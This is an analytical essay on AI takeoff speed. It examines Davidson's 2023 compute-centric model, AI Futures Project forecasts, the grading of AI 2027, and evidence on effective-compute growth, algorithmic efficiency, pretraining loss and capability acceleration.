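None of these marks the start of the 20-to-100 span. An Automated Coder does one kind of work at one kind of company, and AI might reach 20% of all paid cognitive work before or after that milestone. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes closest to the end, but it has to match top experts, while Davidson requires only professional quality. Its definition also ignores whether there is enough computing power to replace everyone. Superintelligence is beyond the end. The group also calls its conversion from research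 ability to general ability very rough.

After the Automated Coder, the speed of progress in the model depends mainly on what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. AI's taste improves, but new ideas become harder to find. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, using the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter instead, which a runaway explosion requires. A growing supply of chips speeds up progress in both cases.

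Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. His revised estimate still gives a 40% chance that the transition would take three years or more.

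In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project revised its takeoff model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. A new algorithm improves an AI only after the developer has trained a model with it, and the earlier version allowed no time for this. The 2023 simulation also leaves out this training time. The revision slows takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts with this update, adjusted both ends of the distribution for the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He set a minimum of six months for a quarter of simulations, to allow for sequential steps that nobody has thought to model. He capped three-quarters of simulations at two, five or ten years, because he thought that including AI's help with hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland also made their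 own takeoff forecasts faster than the model's output. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows and that governments don't slow them down.

These forecasts only loosely support a span of a few years, because they cover a different period and rely heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He also expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought the choice of model mattered more than the values of its inputs.

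### The pace of the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each quantitative prediction with what had happened and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

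The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the one the group had originally plotted, which contained an error. AI's contribution to software research was behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the scenario began. The group averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%.

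By mid-2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The rise may partly reflect a change in what was measured, because the group had meanwhile dropped some predictions about compute and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been disappointing.

The grading is better evidence about dates than about takeoff. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to mid-2028 through mid-2030. This two-year period equals Lifland's median at the time and is twice Kokotajlo's. But the 65% was measured while people did most of the research. Applying it to a period when AI does the research assumes that the feedback will fall short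 of the scenario by the same proportion, and no prediction graded so far tests that assumption.

### Harder tasks at the end of the climb

A wider gap would lengthen the span even if effective compute kept growing quickly. Davidson himself gave two reasons the gap might be wider. The last tasks might need far longer training, and the research group AI Impacts had found that AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and draughts, which makes it odd to expect AI to do the same across most paid work in under ten years. He suggested that progress in these games may have been slow because older methods improved more slowly, investment was smaller and AI wasn't helping with the research. He also suggested that the range from amateur to champion is much wider than the range among people who earn a living at the game.

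Trent Kannegieter's 2023 review of the model, which Davidson encouraged him to publish, gave five independent reasons to expect later dates: worse training data, a lack of abstract reasoning, smaller economic gains from automation, more duplicated research and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But an obstacle that developers overcome before AI can do 20% of tasks would delay the whole takeoff without lengthening it.

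Kannegieter's argument about data is partly of that kind. AI-written text was filling the web, and models trained on it gradually lose the rarer features of human writing. Publishers and authors were suing or withdrawing their work. One study he cited estimated that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026. A general shortage would slow AI at every level. His other point applies more directly to the last tasks. Much professional expertise has never been written down, and an AI can't learn by trial and error where mistakes kill people.

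Later events have undermined the argument about reasoning. Kannegieter pointed out that the best program solved only 31% of a set of visual puzzles that test whether someone can infer a rule from a few examples, while people solved 84%. He concluded that AI needed new breakthroughs and that more compute for existing methods wouldn't be enough. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that coding agents became dependable enough for substantial projects in late 2025, apparently through more data, compute and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), with no visible progress on the supposed missing pieces. He also says that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry in 2026.

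Wiblin still sees a serious argument for a wide gap. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward success automatically. Much of the work at an AI company can't be checked this way, and coding takes up less of employees' time as AI does more of it. Wiblin thinks that the long, messy tasks in AI research could lag behind coding by many years. He also reports a rule of thumb from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. Among tasks that an AI completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle group, but a company still needs staff for the last group.

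In a 2026 post on software engineering, Redwood Research forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people years or even decades. It expected 90% reliability only on those that take people hours or days. This gap is what we would expect if early automation took little compute and the rest took a lot, although the forecasts don't show how much.

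Kannegieter argued that the gap could also widen because of how automation is defined. A firm profits from replacing a worker with an AI that does worse work if it saves more in wages than it loses in output. In his example, a trader earns a bank $150,000 a year and costs it $100,000, which leaves $50,000. A program that earns the bank $140,000 and needs no salary leaves nearly three times as much. Such replacements could carry AI past 20% of tasks early, but they wouldn't help with safety-critical work, where a cheap but unreliable substitute is unacceptable. The 20% threshold would then be lower than Davidson assumed, while the 100% threshold would stay the same.

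Another critic examined the 2023 model's code and showed that it represents this situation poorly. If R is the full-automation requirement and u is the seventh root of the gap between the 20% threshold and R, AI can do 20% of tasks at R/u^7, 5% at R/u^9.5 and its first tasks at R/u^10.5. Widening the gap therefore spreads out the thresholds below 20% too. The 5% threshold is 1.4 OOMs below the 20% threshold when the gap is 4 OOMs, and 2.5 OOMs below when it is 7 OOMs.

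The critic raised the requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, which makes the hardest tasks harder and leaves the 20% threshold at 1e32. Wake-up then came about two and a half years earlier, although neither change should make early automation easier. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower thresholds fixed, the span with these settings grew from 8.6 to 11 years. With almost no gap, the same correction added only 0.1 years.

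Davidson's partial defence is that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they probably do so below it too. But the error shortens long spans and barely affects short ones. It may also have removed too many wide gaps from the Monte Carlo analysis, because the code made early tasks too easy whenever the gap was wide, and the filter then rejected those cases. Both effects suggest that the published distribution gives too little weight to long spans.

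### Smaller returns to research and investment

Automation cuts the span in the best-guess scenario by a factor of 2.5, so anything that weakens the feedback would lengthen the span. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts, and the model allows for this by raising research effort to the power 0.7. Doubling the effort then raises its effect by 62%. This choice of power draws on Tamay Besiroglu's study of machine-learning research, but Kannegieter argued that the study supports a power between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.1, doubling the effort adds only 7%. Changing this one number in the interactive model moved full automation from 2040 to 2045.

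Kokotajlo repeated the test with faster settings and got a delay of two or three years. He also doubted that the penalty should apply to AI assistance. If AI does the coding and every researcher works twice as fast, the number of people pursuing the same ideas doesn't change, so there is no reason to expect more duplication. The objection is persuasive for assistants, but near the end of the span the model expects something closer to large numbers of AI researchers working independently. The objection is weaker for them, unless they share what they learn much better than people do.

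The tasks that AI can't yet do also limit its contribution. In Davidson's equations, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. His best guess of −0.5 allows an eightfold increase when AI does half the tasks. The critic who examined the code also tried −1.25 for research, which allows only a 3.5-fold increase. Davidson says the evidence on ρ is only weakly relevant, so neither value has much support.

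The AI Futures Project's revision of its AI 2027 forecasting model gives some reason to expect weaker feedback. The original model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated delayed the forecast date of full automation by about two years. Accounting for the computing power needed for experiments added another year. The 2023 model already includes diminishing returns and a limit on experiments, so these corrections don't apply to it directly, but they show how easily a forecaster can overstate the early effects of automation.

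Kannegieter's argument about economic growth has a smaller effect on the span. He expected automating half of all tasks to raise output by less than the doubling in Davidson's example, perhaps to 1.5 times its previous level, because replacement AI may do worse work and displaced people often end up in less productive jobs. In the model, raising economic growth from 3% to 7% adds four percentage points to the growth of spending on the largest training run. This is trivial just after wake-up, when that spending grows at more than 90% a year, but becomes noticeable once the largest run has taken its maximum share of the world's chips and spending grows at 22%.

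Limits on chip production could matter more. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. *GATE* (2025), a later automation model, makes it costly to expand computing power rapidly, a cost that the 2023 model mostly leaves out. With its median settings, it reaches full automation in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Kannegieter estimated that losing the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, would set the industry back by 20 months. In 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 30%. A war would lengthen the takeoff only if it happened during the takeoff or if chips were still scarce when the takeoff began.

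Davidson's claim that a span of more than ten years requires full automation to be very difficult also depends on investment continuing. The critic describes a scenario in which AI takes over the easy tasks, a shortage of good data holds back the rest, and disappointed investors cut their spending. The span could then be long even with a moderate compute requirement. The 2023 model can't produce this scenario because it doesn't model data or let investors change their minds.

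### Barriers to adoption

Many reasons to expect a slow transition concern the use of AI rather than its abilities. Companies fear lawsuits, unions negotiate limits, and powerful professions resist change. Kannegieter singled out American healthcare, which makes up 18% of the economy and where the doctors' association has a long record of blocking reform. *GATE* also includes costs for expanding capital other than computers, such as factories and equipment, which slow the growth in output from AI.

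None of this lengthens the 20-to-100 span by itself, because a task counts once AI could readily take it over. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures economic impact separately, for example by the years it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%. If AI could do every cognitive task by 2030 but regulations kept it out of most workplaces until 2050, the span would be short even though the economic transition would be long. So slow adoption of AI in hospitals is not evidence against a three-year span.

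The word "readily" allows organisations only a year to adapt, so the boundary is less clear than this suggests. Rebuilding a firm's records and procedures can take longer than a year, so the need for this work affects capability as Davidson defines it, though a manager's reluctance to begin does not.

Slow adoption can also delay capability indirectly. AI companies fund larger training runs with sales and with money from investors who expect sales, so the runs might stop growing if customers stopped adopting AI. Adoption affects capability most inside the AI companies themselves, because AI they don't use can't speed up their research. Davidson also expected adoption delays to be shortest there.

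### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement is about five matters of fact. The record since 2023 provides the most direct evidence on the growth of effective compute, on spending and on what AI can already do. It provides less evidence on how strongly automation speeds up research, because AI has only recently begun to do much of that research, and the least on the width of the gap.

| Disputed point | A span of less than three years | A span of about three years | A longer span |
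|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of effective compute | about 12x a year, slowing only gradually | fast at present, then slower as growth in chips and staff weakens | data shortages or limits on chip supply slow it before AI can do the last tasks |
| Whether spending can keep growing | yes, until full automation is close | yes, though more slowly | investors retreat if the later tasks resist automation |
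| How much AI can already do | about 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 | nearly all coding within a few years, with research judgement following | mostly work that a computer can check, with messy work far behind |
| How strongly automation feeds back into research | strongly enough to bring full automation forward by a year or two | substantially, but experiments and retraining take time | weakly, because of duplicated effort and the tasks left to people |
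| Width of the gap | 4 OOMs or fewer, with a much lower requirement for full automation | 3 to 4 OOMs | perhaps 7 OOMs, because the last tasks need much longer training or new kinds of data |

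## How fast effective compute has grown

Of the five disputed points, the growth of effective compute is the best measured. According to Epoch AI's figures, the effective compute of the largest training runs has grown by 10x to 14x a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. In the 2023 model, it grew by a little over half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms account for most of the difference, but they are also the component researchers measure least well.

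### What the model predicted

The growth rates that people quote for the model range from 2.5x to 5x a year, because they describe different conditions.

Davidson's toy model starts at wake-up. In it, spending grows at an instantaneous rate of 97% a year, FLOP per dollar at 23% and software at 31%. These rates add up to 151%, which multiplies effective compute by 4.5 a year, or 0.66 OOMs (Open Philanthropy published the rounded figure of 0.7). Once the largest training run has taken its maximum share of the world's chips, growth falls to 0.4 OOMs a year, or 2.5x. Neither rate includes any help from AI. For 2022 to 2030, the longer report's growth rates for spending, FLOP per dollar and software together multiply effective compute by 3.5 a year.

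Crox got 2.5x a year from the settings of the interactive version, where spending on chips grows 19% a year faster than the world economy, which itself grows 3%. The largest run's share of the chips grows 54.75%, and inputs to software research grow 18% plus population growth. If these are ordinary annual rates, they multiply to about 2.4x before any gain in FLOP per dollar. But the 54.75% appears to be an instantaneous rate, because over eight years it would then give exactly the 80-fold rise in the longer report, while an ordinary rate would give only a 33-fold rise. If all the settings are instantaneous rates and FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, they imply about 3.4x a year. Crox's 2.5x is therefore probably too low, and its agreement with the model's later rate of 0.4 OOMs a year is a coincidence.

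Alexander's figure for predicted growth, 3.6x a year, fits this second reading. It includes 30% a year from algorithmic efficiency, which leaves 2.8x for physical compute, close to the 2.7x in the longer report's projections. His measured rate of 10.7x breaks down into 3x for algorithms and 3.6x for physical compute.

| Yearly growth | What the figure describes | OOMs a year | Growth over three years |
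|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | the model just after wake-up | 0.7 | 125x |
| 2.5x | the model later, with the largest run's share of chips at its ceiling | 0.4 | 16x |
| 3.5x | the longer report's projections for 2022 to 2030, before wake-up | 0.54 | 43x |
| 2.5x | Crox's reading of the interactive version | 0.4 | 16x |
| 3.6x | Alexander's figure for the forecast | 0.56 | 47x |
| 12x | Epoch AI's measurements, as Crox combined them | 1.08 | 1,700x |

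The fair comparison for 2023 to 2026 is with the model's prediction of 3.5x growth per year if wake-up had not yet happened, or 4.5x to 5x if it had. Measured in orders of magnitude, effective compute grew between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the model predicted. Crox's comparison puts the ratio at 2.7. After three years of growth at 12x per year, the largest run has 14 times as much effective compute as it would have at even the model's fastest rate.

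Davidson knew his rates were low by historical standards. He put growth over the previous decade at about 1 OOM a year, with 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. So the model forecast a slowdown, followed by a recovery to about 1.3 OOMs a year during takeoff as AI began to help. The slowdown didn't happen, and at 12x a year, the Monte Carlo analysis's median gap of 3.3 OOMs would take about three years to cross without any help from AI.

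### Physical compute

The table below breaks the prediction into its components. The measured figures are those Epoch AI had published when Crox updated the model in 2025.

| Component, growth per year | Model, before wake-up | Model, just after wake-up | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | 2.1x | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.26x | 1.26x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Physical training compute | 2.7x | 3.3x | 3.5x to 4.6x |
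| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.32x | 1.36x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.5x | 4.5x | 10.5x to 14x |

Epoch AI's estimates of compute growth aren't quite consistent. Spending growth of 2.6x and hardware improvement of 35% imply that physical compute grows 3.5x a year, but a direct count of the FLOP in large training runs gives 4.6x. The hardware estimate depends on the years measured, which explains why Alexander and Crox reached 10.7x and 12x from Epoch's data. The discrepancy is small compared with the error in the forecast for algorithms, which accounts for two-thirds of the model's shortfall using the growth rates before wake-up and four-fifths using the rates just after it.

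Physical compute kept growing at nearly the same pace into 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) took about 2e25 FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (released July 2025) took about 5e26. That is a 25-fold rise in 28 months, or about 4x a year.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grew more slowly. OpenAI's staff say in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation about that model, that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly a hundredfold increase. By that convention, GPT-4.5 was a tenfold step released almost two years after GPT-4, or a little over 3x a year. One forecaster estimates that the computing systems of 2024 could pretrain models with 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, and that models from 2028 to 2030 might use 900 times GPT-4's compute. These estimates also imply growth of about 3x a year over the decade.

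Crox expected energy supply to be the first physical limit, capping a single training run at about 1e29 FLOP. That is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, which leaves a little under four years of growth at 4x a year. He put the limit from scarce training data ten times higher than the energy limit, and the limit from delays in moving data between chips a hundred times higher.

### Why the largest run is harder to define

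In the 2023 model, a single number, the size of the largest training run, determines what AI can do. This was a reasonable simplification when nearly all compute went into pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have put much more of it into reinforcement learning. By the time of Grok 4, this stage used nearly as much compute as pretraining. Several models can also share one pretraining run and differ only in what was done afterwards, so counting pretraining FLOP would show no progress between them.

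Models with similar pretraining loss, which measures errors in predicting text, can differ greatly in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of that improvement to reinforcement learning. If the scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

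Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests something similar from a broader comparison of open-weight reasoning models. Among models that were equally good at predicting text, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether the text was code, web pages or mixed training data. Roughly half of the progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure reliably applies to the leading closed models.

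Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before replying can solve problems it would otherwise fail, with no increase in training compute. The 2023 takeoff model partly allows for this, since a very large supply of compute for running AI can bring full automation forward. But Davidson's thresholds are amounts of training compute, and they fall if longer reasoning can replace a larger training run.

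A single training run also shows only part of a company's effort. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, which is about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, other models and customers' use. A company that divides its spending this way can make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, by shifting computing from other uses. Davidson expected this source of growth to matter early in takeoff.

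None of this lowers the growth estimate for effective compute, because the 2023 model counts every improvement in method as an increase in effective compute. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore belong in the total. Estimates that compare only how well models predict text leave out these gains, and in that respect 12x a year may be too low.

### Algorithmic efficiency

The 2023 model has software doubling every 2.5 years at first, while Epoch AI's figure of 3x a year means a doubling every seven or eight months. Elsewhere in the same Open Philanthropy summary, in the passage on superintelligence, Davidson writes that software was already doubling roughly once a year. He adds that a less cautious assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

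Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer result. The simplest way is to fix a score and track how much compute successive methods need to reach it, as the ImageNet study did. Another is to take many published models of different sizes and dates, fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date, and use the date term to measure algorithmic progress. A company with its own training records can make a more exact estimate because it knows how each method's performance improves with scale.

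All three approaches assume that a better algorithm saves about the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) showed that this is often wrong. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the earlier design grows with the size of the training run, so algorithmic progress for small models was far slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

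The finding means that part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on growth in physical compute, so the two would slow down together. Effective compute at the frontier may still have grown as fast as Epoch AI reports, because the largest runs did get the larger gains.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could distort a company's measurements. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The measured efficiency gain is 1e26 divided by 3e25, or about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company would instead train with the 2026 algorithms at the old budget of 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that result,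 the gain is 2.5x.

Davidson concludes that the distortion is small when companies measure progress over months or a single year, because compute doesn't rise much in that time. He suspects that companies use the first calculation, and that rumours of 10x yearly efficiency gains are based on it. If those rumours are true, effective compute is growing by about 40x a year, and a gap of 3.3 OOMs would take only two years to cross.

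His conclusion deserves some caution. Whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress on fixed hardware depends on a ratio he calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Moving from 3.3x to 2.5x cuts r by about a quarter. As an illustration, a cut of that size would lower the 2023 model's value of 1.25 to just under 1, so a modest correction could change whether progress speeds up or fades.

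Controlled experiments give lower rates than 3x a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year, with a doubling time of 13 months. Over the same period, the 2023 model's rate would give about a fivefold gain, and Epoch AI's more than 700-fold.

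These experiments used at most 1e19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4, so they miss any gain that appears only at large scale. They also exclude whatever companies keep secret. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design had a different purpose, which was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. The experiments may instead overstate the gains from better data, because careful selection helps small models most, while a large model can learn from a bigger and messier collection.

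The importance of data is a problem for the 2023 model, which doesn't represent data separately. If most past gains came from collecting and filtering web pages, progress could slow when developers run out of pages to filter, unless AI-written training data can replace them. Patel and Han see no particular reason to think it can't. They add that testing data sets against each other is research that AI could easily automate.

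Developers also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that this small developer matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run cost about $500,000 and used half as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a 50-fold advantage equals three and a half years of progress. Estimates from published models could therefore be years behind the best private methods, and the progress they measure could also be the spread of existing methods rather than the discovery of new ones.

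The newer work makes the estimate of 3x a year less certain, but it doesn't support the 2023 model's figure. Even the small-scale experiments, which should give a low estimate, show efficiency doubling more than twice as fast as the model assumed. If algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.9x a year and physical compute by 4x, effective compute would grow by about 7.5x a year, or 0.88 OOMs, which is still faster than the model's rate just after wake-up.

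### The drop in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct record of its own progress in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an ability that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that companies should track this ability with a shared measure. The measure is the loss. A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. Over N tokens,

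loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to the correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

OpenAI tests its models on its private code. In *GPT 4.5*, its staff call this code a very good test because they know it isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it from there.

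Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three and a half years before it. The fit excludes a stronger model that OpenAI hadn't released.

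A standard scaling law shows how surprising this is. It takes the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and A and α are constants. If effective compute grows at an instantaneous rate g, the loss falls at a rate of α × g × (L − E). The last term shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute produces a slower and slower fall. For the fall to become seven times as steep, g has to become about seven times as large.

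The data make most sense if effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining had barely been growing before the break. If it had been growing 1.5x a year, multiplying g by seven would mean growth of about 17x a year, which is fast but believable. If it had been growing 12x a year, the same change would mean growth of about 36 million times a year, which is absurd.

Other evidence supports that reading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In that period, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from the later stages of training and from reasoning. The exception to the flat loss was GPT-4.5. In early 2025, its much larger size let it reach about the same loss as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI then returned to models with a higher loss.

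gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had far more chips than it had been using for pretraining and could train several larger models in quick succession. Five or six months separate that model from GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months, so the timing fits. gw thinks that anyone who sees a lasting acceleration should have to show why this explanation fails.

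On this account, part of the steep rise since February is progress that was missing from the flat line before it. Averaging over the whole period roughly allows for this. Adding about 0.08 from before the break to 0.12 from after it gives 0.2 in four and a quarter years, or a little under 0.05 a year. That is twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the recent one.

The measurements have weaknesses of their own:

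- Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, the data understate progress in the early years and exaggerate the break.
- The sample of test text is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase doubts.
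- All the text is code from one company. Putting more code into the training data would lower this loss without an equal gain elsewhere.
- Release dates can be months later than the end of training, and a handful of models determine the second line.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could alter its model's perplexity without changing what the model can do. For example, a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. They also think that further reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI that can do all AI research. If so, even an accurate record of the loss would be little help in judging how close full automation is.

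Data from a second company may eventually show whether this is a recovery at OpenAI or a wider acceleration. On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan considers the loss a valuable research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

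### Whether capabilities have accelerated

Capability scores include the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so they can reflect progress that doesn't appear in the loss. The best score on the ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. A year earlier, Epoch AI had given Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The 20-point difference suggests that progress in 2026 was faster than the trend, but it isn't strong evidence because it comes from only two models and the intervals are wide.

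An earlier change was clearer. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more carefully. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards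 against choosing a complicated curve just because it closely matches the data it was fitted to.

The first three measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards fit almost as well, so the test can't determine the exact rate or show whether progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI got similar results when it prepared the data in four different ways.

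Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that its other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI progress on paid work in general may not have sped up as much, and the 20-to-100 span depends on that wider range of tasks.

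nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that continues into 2026, breaks down the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no change that year but doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company's line was roughly straight before and after its own break. The second change may therefore be the same step, taken later, rather than the start of continuous acceleration, although many people attribute it to AI's help with research.

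In the 2023 model, feedback keeps accelerating progress as AI automates more tasks. Reinforcement learning could instead have raised the pace once, as developers increased its share of compute from almost nothing to about half. The difference matters for the forecast because growth from a rising share of compute eventually runs out, as does growth from using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run.

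The loss and the ECI also diverge in 2026, when OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend but the ECI doesn't. METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, so two models that predict text equally well can gain very different amounts from longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

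There is a more basic problem with all of these comparisons: capability has no natural unit. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. Counting the two steps in ability as equal is a choice made for convenience. One critic compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. A different scale would keep every model in the same order but could turn a straight line into a curve.

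The same critic argues that agreement between measures proves less than it seems to. People write benchmarks with existing models in mind, and developers train models to do well on the kinds of tasks benchmarks contain. The way researchers measure AI could therefore have caused the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons.

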